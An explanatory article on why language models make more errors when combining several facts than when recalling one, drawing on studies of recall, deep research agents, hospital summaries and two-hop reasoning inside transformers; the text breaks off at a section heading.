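# Errors in language model answers that combine several facts, and how to review them

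## Recalling one fact and combining several

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to the word that comes next. The weights do not contain a readable list of facts, but a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will almost certainly produce "Budapest", because its weights have been shaped by the many sentences in which those words appear together.

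The other source of an answer is the prompt, which includes the question and any documents, search results or earlier conversation that come with it. Prompt text matters because facts change after training ends, and because many questions concern material that was never in the training data. Sometimes the two sources disagree. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this by giving 31 openly available models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, though model families differed a good deal. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made the false answer more likely in every model. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave the memorised answer, by as much as 95 percentage points. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters (adjustable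 values), so the exact figures may not apply to the biggest systems. But a reader who sees only the answer cannot reliably tell whether it came from the weights or the prompt.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model's statements can be judged on *factuality*, which is agreement with the world, and on *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the sources supplied to the model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ. A prompt contains a sentence saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is factual but unfaithful to the source. Someone who studies summarisation might call this answer a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering probably would not.

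The confusion over the word "hallucination" comes partly from its history. As Liu and colleagues recount, machine translation researchers first used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any content that the source did not support, even if true, and later it came to mean fluent falsehoods in general. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, keeps both senses as "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into three types, according to whether the output conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established fact. Their respective examples are a summary that calls a friend named Hill "Lucas", an answer about the basketball commissioner Adam Silver that shifts to his predecessor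 Stern, and an answer that names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

People disagree about whether every error should be called a hallucination. In *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a complaint by Mike Caulfield, who is known for a method of checking online claims. Caulfield says the word once meant things made up out of nothing but now covers any imperfect summary, which makes it nearly worthless. Willison also describes a case in which Google's AI overview summarised a fan-fiction page and announced a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. Readers objected to the label because the model had done its job. Willison agreed about the model but still applied the word to the system as a whole, since it was telling people something untrue.

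Researchers also disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are only one kind of error (a spelling mistake is another). For Liu and colleagues, an agent that has correct information but picks a poor plan has erred without hallucinating. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want to reserve the term for confident errors, so that a wrong answer with an honest hedge counts as a hypothesis. They argue that models separate their right answers from their wrong ones rather badly, so withholding uncertain answers also removes many correct ones. In a simulation, a model that was wrong a quarter of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Hedging keeps those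 answers available. The question-answering benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) similarly counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination.

Here the word means a plausible statement by a model that is either false or not supported by the sources the model received. The tone of the statement doesn't matter, because someone relying on a document needs to find the false sentence however the model phrased it. The claim about the *Encanto* sequel counts because it is false, even though it matches its source page. Bad plans, omissions and a plain "I don't know" do not count. Zhang and colleagues also count everything that nobody can verify, but here an unverifiable statement counts only if the model had sources and they don't support it.

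### Recall tasks and synthesis tasks

Suppose a model writes that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and that the tower is therefore older. Both dates are right, but the conclusion is false. A checker who looks up only the dates will miss the error.

The two dates are *component claims*, statements that one fact or one passage can confirm or refute. The sentence about age is a *linking claim* because it relates component claims, in this case by order. Other linking claims assert a comparison, a cause, an identity, a total or a generalisation. A *recall task* asks for one fact, such as either of the dates. A *synthesis task* requires relating two or more facts. The facts may come from the model's weights, from documents or from both, as when a user supplies a contract and asks whether it predates a statute whose date the model must recall.

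Other papers make similar distinctions under different names. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark built on errors in machine-written summaries, has a category for events in the wrong order and wrong connections between statements. *HAD* (2025), a later classification, separates a "factual recall error", where a single fact is wrong, from a "factual inference error", which includes confusing time periods and placing causes after their effects. The match with "factual inference error" is loose because that category also includes leaving out key details.

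Some synthesis tasks form a chain. "When was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two *hops*, from the film to its director and from the director to a date of birth. Steven Spielberg, whom the question never mentions, is the *bridge entity*. The question about the bridge and the tower involves no such chain, because each date can be recalled independently before the two are compared.

Some evidence suggests that even strong models are worse at working out consequences than at reporting what they have observed. *HalluWorld* (2026) questioned a dozen leading and open models about small artificial worlds in which a program can compute every correct answer. The leading models reported what they had directly observed almost perfectly, but they made errors in remembering earlier observations and in working out what would follow from an action.

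### Why well-known facts are the easy case

A capital city appears in training text many thousands of times, in many kinds of sentences. Both the frequency and the variety of wording seem to matter.

For frequency, the broadest measurement comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, down to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system then searched for each of the 8,913 references and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Combined with a rating for relevance, this gave a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of conventional design and known size, the scores followed the curve

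quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic (a stand-in for how often training text covers it), and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so a tenfold larger model gains about three times as much, inside the brackets, as a tenfold better-covered topic. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation.

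The best model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. That gap is weak evidence that coverage affects accuracy, because each score rests on at most ten references and this model's scores hardly tracked coverage across all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model scoring near the maximum on almost every topic. The evidence across models is firmer, with 37 of the 38 scoring better on better-covered topics. Larger models also gave correct references to more obscure papers. Among the references that Llama 3.1 got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version.

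Counts of published works are an indirect measure of training text. *LMEnt* (2025) could count mentions in the actual training data of its models, and found the same thing, better recall of more frequent facts. There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble at the rare end. Some facts follow no pattern, and birthdays are the standard example: nothing else about a person gives the date away. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even when the text contains no mistakes. (Later training can teach it to decline, though the usual scoring of tests rewards a guess.)

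Varying the wording of a fact in training helps a model in ways that repetition does not. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with artificial training text in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied what models can do with a fact after learning it. They trained small models on invented facts, for example that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some models saw the same statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. Others saw 24 varied examples, which were rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge. Some test questions required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

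Lenient grading gave credit for stating the fact, while strict grading gave credit only for the right conclusion. After training on repetition, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, meaning that the models could often recite the fact but not apply it. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 or 4 points. More repetition did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. Varied wording improved them even when O'Neill and colleagues removed every worked application from the training examples and left only plain questions and paraphrases. In that case, the difference between the lenient and strict scores fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

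These were models of 4 and 8 billion parameters learning facts after their main training, and the effect during main training seems less consistent. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that paraphrases helped models of 7 billion parameters and up to learn facts when each training step used a small batch of text, but it cites an earlier experiment with very large batches in which paraphrases made factual learning worse. Still, the effect bears fairly directly on synthesis, because a model may pass a recall test on a fact that its training text states in one fixed form and then be unable to use that fact in a longer argument.

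### Facts that are stored but do not come out

When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or the fact may be in its weights but the question fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations against each other in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

WikiProfile is a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of another band formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test *encoding*, which is whether the model's weights hold the fact. For these, the model receives the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Four questions test recall without that help. Two follow the article's direction (who was the bassist?)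 and two reverse it (which band did Paterson form?). In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other uses everyday wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, with and without "thinking" (a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer). A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either encoding question, and as recalled only if it was right more than half the time on all four recall questions.

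By this measure, the frontier models of early 2026, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly and 11–12% with thinking. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

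Part of the gap between those figures comes from the definitions, since passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. The definitions don't account for all of it, because GPT-5 directly recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded even when the questions ran in the article's own direction. The restriction to Wikipedia is probably the more serious limit. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and these results don't show that a model has stored 95% of what is in company filings or local archives. Smith and colleagues scored only the answers that models gave, so the low scores they found on thinly covered topics could reflect facts the models had not stored or facts they had stored but could not recall.

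Popularity affected recall much more than it affected encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones.

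GPT-5 also did worse on reverse questions (74%) than on forward ones (82.9%). Earlier researchers had named this weakness the reversal curse, and a common explanation was that a model trained on "A is B" never learns that B is A. The multiple-choice results count against that explanation, at least for these facts. When the answer was among the options, models did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones, and nine of the thirteen did better. The models seem to have learned the association in both directions but have trouble producing the answer unaided. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

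Surprisingly, thinking helps a model even with questions that have only one step. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is that thinking gives the model extra computation. When they replaced a model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second reason, which had a larger effect, is that the model writes down related facts that make the right answer easier to produce. If those facts are wrong, the final answer is more likely to be wrong too.

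### Telling a failed link from a failed recall

A model may therefore give the wrong birth date for the director of *Jaws* for several reasons. Its weights may lack one of the two facts it needs, which are who directed the film and when he was born. The weights may contain both facts, but the model may fail to recall one of them. Or the model may be able to recall each fact separately but fail to combine them.

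If a model directly recalls 70% of facts, near the WikiProfile result, and failures on different facts are independent, it will recall both facts for a two-fact question 49% of the time, before it has to link them. At 88% recall, the figure with thinking, this rises to 77%. This estimate is rough because failures cluster on rare subjects and the WikiProfile standard is strict. But a test that reports only the share of two-fact questions a model got wrong would count all of these recall failures as reasoning errors.

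The obvious remedy is to check recall first, though the format of the question can affect the result. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of two open models, asking for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model had one store of facts, a fact it could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it had learned to handle. The expected fact was unavailable in 47.9% of cases for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger. In related models, Elhelo and colleagues also found that largely separate sets of internal components supported the same fact in different formats, including two-hop questions.

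A correct multiple-choice answer about Spielberg is weak evidence that the model can recall his name when a longer question depends on it. A fair test presents each component question separately, without answer options, and in the direction the combined question needs, from the film to the director. It then scores the combined question only where the model answered every component correctly. The share of these combined questions that the model still gets wrong is the *compositionality gap*, the part of the error rate that comes from combining facts.

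## How much more often errors appear when facts are combined

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, even when every claim in them is equally reliable. If an answer makes n claims, each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then the whole answer is correct with probability pⁿ. For 50 claims at 98%, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of such answers contain at least one error. Combining facts plays no part in this calculation, so a list of 50 unrelated capital cities, each 98% likely to be right, would contain an error just as often.

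The share of claims that are wrong is a better guide to how hard synthesis is than the share of documents with an error, because a longer document is more likely to contain an error even when each claim is just as likely to be right.

By the same arithmetic, a model that recalls each fact 90% of the time has a baseline accuracy of 81% on two-hop questions. Only a lower score suggests that the model has extra difficulty linking the facts.

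### When errors cluster

The baseline changes if errors are correlated, as they probably are on obscure subjects. For two facts with the same recall rate p, the chance of recalling both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two successes. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the model always recalls both facts or neither. At 90% recall, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected score from 81% to 85.5%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 90%. A model that scores exactly 81% may therefore be failing to link some facts that it knows. There is also a floor. Even if the two recall failures never fall on the same question, together they can spoil only 20% of the questions. A score of 70% would need some other explanation, such as a failure to link the facts or worse recall inside the longer question.

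In a long report, clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer documents. Suppose that half of a model's 50-claim reports cover familiar subjects, on which it gets 99.9% of claims right, and half cover obscure ones, on which it gets 96.1% right. The average is still 98%. About 95% of the familiar reports and 14% of the obscure ones would have no errors, or 54% of all reports, compared with 36% if every claim had the same 98% chance of being right. Someone who finds one error in a report therefore has some reason to expect more.

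### Error rates inside three research systems

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) report some of the most detailed recent measurements in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* They studied three *deep research systems*, in which one or more model agents search the web and write a long report with citations. In May 2026, these systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) held the top three places among open-source systems on a leading benchmark.

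Each system divides the work among agents. A searcher fetches web pages and shortens them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner, which outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter, which drafts it chapter by chapter.

Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each, or about 200 per agent in total (110 for some). GPT-5 mini then compared each sentence with the material the agent had received, so an agent was not blamed for accurately repeating a mistake in that material. A sentence counted as a mistake if the agent's input did not support it, if it relied on input that had no citation, or if it dropped any of the citations it should have kept. An excerpt copied from a page counted as a mistake only if it left out necessary context.

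| System | Output | Made from | Model | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Page excerpts | One page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Search summaries | All pages returned for a query | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Excerpts and search summaries | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner's outline | Excerpts and search summaries | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
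| AI-Q | Orchestrator's report | Notes, outline and source list | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Page excerpts | One page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Page summaries | One page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | Page summaries and excerpts | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter's draft | Notes and analyses | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator's edits | Draft and analyses | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
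| TrajectoryKit | Page summaries | One page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's answers | Search results and full pages | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator's report | Answers and page summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Output made from a single page had mistakes 0.9% to 14.9% of the time. In AI-Q's search summaries, which cover up to three pages, 62.0% of sentences had mistakes. One summary stated that a new US Space Force office would ensure that tracking data reached NASA and allied partners, but none of the retrieved pages included that commitment.

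### Does combining explain the difference?

Some of these mistakes are citation faults, and an agent with only one source can rarely cite the wrong one. This has little effect on the 62.0% figure, because the method counts a search summary as citing all the pages behind it. It has more effect on the figures for agents that write notes and reports, but those can be adjusted. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher, 92% of those by MS-Agent's researcher and 78% of those by its reporter. Multiplying these shares by the mistake rates gives unsupported statements in about 56%, 43% and 48% of their sentences, which is still far above the rates for single pages.

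The agents also ran different models. Tavily is an outside search service, so the 62.0% reflects a summariser that none of the other agents used. But in MS-Agent the differences between models should have favoured the agents that combined sources. Its page summaries came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, and only one sentence in 110 had a mistake. Its researcher ran the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in nearly half its sentences. (MS-Agent passes very short pages along unchanged instead of summarising them, which may flatter the 0.9%.)

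TrajectoryKit comes closest to a controlled comparison because it runs gpt-oss-20b at every stage. The mistake rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for the researcher's answers, and most mistakes at both stages were hallucinations. Differences between models cannot explain this increase. It may still have causes other than combining facts, because the researcher also handles more text, runs its own searches and has a less well-defined task than summarising a page.

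The automated judge is another weak point. Human annotators checked 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third person settling disagreements, and the judge's label matched theirs in 76% of cases. Some of the mismatches may have been about which kind of fault a sentence had. More worryingly, the judge may miss supporting passages more often when it has many documents to search, and so record hallucinations that aren't there. That would inflate the rates for the agents that combine sources. It seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1% and 47%, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

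These results are fairly good evidence that small models make more errors when they work from several sources, but much weaker evidence about the strongest models. AI-Q's planner worked from the same kinds of material as its researcher but ran GPT-5.2, and its mistake rate was 22.0%, against 70.8% for the researcher. The planner's rate leaves out missing citations, which are normal in an outline, but the researcher's rate is still 56% when only hallucinations are counted. For AI-Q's orchestrator, which also ran GPT-5.2, hallucinations were 31% of the mistakes, or about one sentence in ten. No agent used GPT-5.2 to summarise a single page, so there is no way to tell how many of those hallucinations come from combining sources.

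### Where the errors in the final reports began

Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in the finished reports to their source, because much of what an early agent writes never reaches the reader. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of these errors to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the search summaries. In MS-Agent, they attributed 52.6% to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, they attributed all of them to the orchestrator.

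The tracing method may overstate the last agent's share of errors, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was the last agent at fault, and some of those sentences may also contain earlier mistakes.

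Most of the AI-Q orchestrator's faults concerned citations. In one case, it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders without citing the letter. The statement accurately reflected the note, but a reader would have had to find the source again. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, compared with 11% for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them.

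All three systems did poorly on *citation recall*, the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. MS-Agent scored lower partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. Citation errors may be easier to fix than hallucinations, since two simple changes to AI-Q raised its citation recall by about five points.

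### An earlier test with two to ten documents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, studied how errors change with the number of documents. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to list what sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 news articles or conversations contained on a particular subtopic. Another model then compared each item with a list of points known to be in the documents. Up to 45% of the items for news and up to 75% for conversations matched none of the relevant points.

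Those percentages don't measure what happens when a model goes from one source to several, because the experiment had no one-document condition. As the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, the rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, although it rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With more documents, the models clearly left out more of the relevant points. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 items themselves and found that most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general. Many of those statements would not count as hallucinations under the definition used here, because an off-topic statement can be faithful to its source.

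Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing how models combine facts. Belem and colleagues asked the models to list only the points that appeared in at least two documents, which required comparing the documents. On average, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Fewer answers were acceptable, because a point found in only one document now counted as an error. That seems fair, because presenting such a point as shared makes a false linking claim, even if the point itself is accurate.

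In trials where the documents did not discuss the requested subtopic, GPT-3.5 Turbo still produced a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%. These mistakes became more common as the number of documents grew.

### Long reports and invented links

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, tests complete research reports. Its tasks started as real requests from Perplexity users, which its developers anonymized and filtered for difficulty. According to Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that collects scores on the benchmark, it has 100 tasks in ten fields, and experts wrote the grading criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, presentation and citations. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Steel.dev lists scores of 59.0% for Google's Gemini Deep Research, 52.1% for OpenAI's research agent based on o3, and 46.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and code execution.

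Reports also lose marks for what they leave out, so a score of 59.0% does not mean that 41% of the statements were false. DRACO shows that these systems' long reports fell well short of what experts wanted, but without a matching set of single-fact questions, it cannot show how much of the shortfall came from combining facts.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports how often ten systems invented links when answering 100 research questions. A link counted as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. These are rates per link, so the greater length of the agents' reports does not explain the difference.

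With ordinary search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 16 links per question, of which 4.8% were invented, or fewer than one per answer. As a deep research agent, it gave about 113, of which 13.3% were invented, or roughly 15 per report. The number of invented links therefore rose about twentyfold. The sevenfold rise in links contributed more to this than the rise in the rate of invention, which was a little less than threefold.

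This pattern doesn't hold for every agent. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 links per question and invented only 3.5% of them, a lower rate than any OpenAI search model in the test. The agents' combined rate of 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not examine how it works internally. These figures are only indirect evidence about synthesis, because an invented web address is not a linking claim.

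### Summaries of patient records

A summary of a hospital stay combines notes that many people wrote over several days. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a summarising tool in the electronic records of a seven-hospital health system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations.

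That comes to about 60 claims per summary, seven of them flagged. If the errors were independent, only about one summary in 2,000 would have none. If errors cluster in certain summaries, error-free ones would be more common, but a doctor should still expect several flagged claims in a typical summary.

The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, which came from just five summaries. The remaining 3% is large enough to matter when the measured rate is 11.79%. If the detector disagreed with physicians equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 15% if every one was a missed error. Yesil Science also reports that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. When it summarised a record twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time.

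The 11.79% error rate in the hospital study is per claim, so the length of the summaries does not explain it. But the study did not compare these summaries with summaries of a single note, and it reports one overall figure that combines errors such as a wrong dose with errors such as a false statement about why a doctor changed the dose. The study therefore shows that the error rate can be high when a model combines facts, but not that combining them caused the errors.

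Other medical evaluations have found far fewer errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from model-generated clinical notes and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated. Of those, 44% were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. A sentence can contain several claims, so the rate per claim may have been lower. Stanford University (2026) also reports that errors were rare in a small pilot of a tool that writes discharge summaries. The evaluations used different systems, records and definitions of an error, which could easily explain the range from 1.47% to 11.79%.

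People also make mistakes when they summarise records, so a human baseline is useful. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions, in which senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in AI-drafted summaries than in physician-written ones. The difficulty of the task therefore does not explain all the errors, at least for that tool.

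### Chains in which the model has all the facts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate failures to combine facts from gaps and errors in a model's knowledge. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in four groups. Two groups cover knowledge that a model has wrong or lacks, a third covers failures to follow instructions, and the fourth, "reasoning errors", covers cases in which the model has the facts it needs but fails to combine them.

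For 23 of the 24 models tested, the reasoning group had the highest error rate. GPT-5.2 scored 24.7% there, against 17.8% for wrong knowledge, 5.6% for missing knowledge and 15.4% for instructions. This looks like strong evidence that combining facts is the hardest part, but the reasoning figure is a plain average over ten tasks, two of which are mathematics and writing code. Without those two, the rates for three leading models of late 2025 drop below their rates for wrong knowledge:

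| Model | Reasoning, all ten tasks | Reasoning, without mathematics and code | Wrong knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 14.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.7% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.2% | 9.8% | 16.3% |

The figures also mix different kinds of failure. On open-ended tasks such as summarisation, a model marks each answer from 0 to 5, and Wu and colleagues treat the lost marks as hallucination. A summary marked 4 therefore counts as 20% hallucination in the average, even if it contains nothing false and lost the mark for another reason.

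One of the ten tasks comes much closer to testing only whether a model can combine facts. It asks the model to follow a chain of linked facts, and the prompts in the reasoning group tend to contain everything needed to solve the problem. GPT-5.2 got 97.4% of these chains right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.2% and Gemini 3 Pro got 100%. Most of the older models also scored above 95%, though Grok 4.1 scored only 42.7%. A related task built around sub-questions was harder, with scores of 63.7% for GPT-5.2, 66.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 86.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

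So most of these models can follow a simple chain with little difficulty when they are given the facts. This does not show how large the compositionality gap is when a model has to recall the facts from its weights.

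## Why a model can know each fact and still fail to connect them

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They measured it with multi-hop questions about facts that were unlikely to have appeared together in training text. If a model can answer both sub-questions for 30 out of 100 two-hop questions, but answers only 18 of those 30 questions correctly, its gap is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

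A larger model might know both facts for 70 of the questions and answer 42 of them correctly. It gets more than twice as many questions right, but its gap is still 40%. Press and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, where the larger versions improved faster on single facts than on combined questions, so the gap did not shrink. Those models are several years old, and later evidence on the effect of size is more mixed.

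### How a transformer answers a two-hop question

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a representation. A stack of layers then updates these representations in order. One part of each layer moves information between tokens, and another part adds associations stored in that layer's weights. The model goes through the stack once to choose the next token, so if it has to answer a two-hop question immediately, both hops must happen in that single pass.

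In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process in six open models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what a representation encoded, they inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to name and describe something. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they took the representation to encode him.

In the early layers, the representation at the word "Imagine" comes to encode Lennon, the bridge entity. In the middle layers, that information moves to the last word of the prompt. The later layers use it to look up Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17.

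If the bridge entity appears late in the forward pass, the model may already have gone past the layers that could have supplied the second fact. Each layer can add only what its own weights hold, and the pass never goes back to an earlier layer.

To test this, Biran and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both sub-questions. The bridge entity was readable about as often in these failures (41–78%, depending on the model) as in successes (46–75%). The final answer was readable much less often in failures (33–65%) than in successes (71–86%). The models therefore seem to fail mainly at the second hop.

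The researchers then copied a representation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that a bridge entity identified late could pass through the layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one such change produced the right answer. That is an upper limit on what the repair could achieve, because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as fixed if any pair worked.

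The direct evidence about timing is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the hops correspond so closely to successive groups of layers.

### Facts that never met in training text

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without making two hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because her name and the country's often occur in the same texts. The researchers therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

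Invented facts allow a stricter test, because no earlier text can contain the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught such facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. Two facts that a model learned separately and that no text has brought together therefore seem to be the hardest to combine.

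### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured how much it matters whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's weights. They used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, to ask questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They turned reasoning off so each model had to answer immediately.

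The memory test included only chains for which a model had answered every single-fact question correctly. The prompt test stated the facts but used invented names for every person and thing, so the model could not answer from memory. It also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

At two hops, the three main models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 100% of the chains correctly when the prompt stated the facts, but only 37–64% from memory. At four or more hops, they answered 12% or less correctly from memory.

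Some of these may be recall failures, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If independent recall failures were the only problem, scores of 64% and 37% would mean the models recalled each fact only 80% and 61% of the time, respectively, which is low for facts they had already stated correctly.

The mechanism described above may explain why stating the facts in the prompt helps, since any layer can draw on the prompt, while a fact in the weights is available only in certain layers. Accuracy still fell as the chains grew longer. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of chains correctly at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. The models did best when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and memory. With both, they scored 36–71% at six hops, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone.

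### Why the graph task was harder

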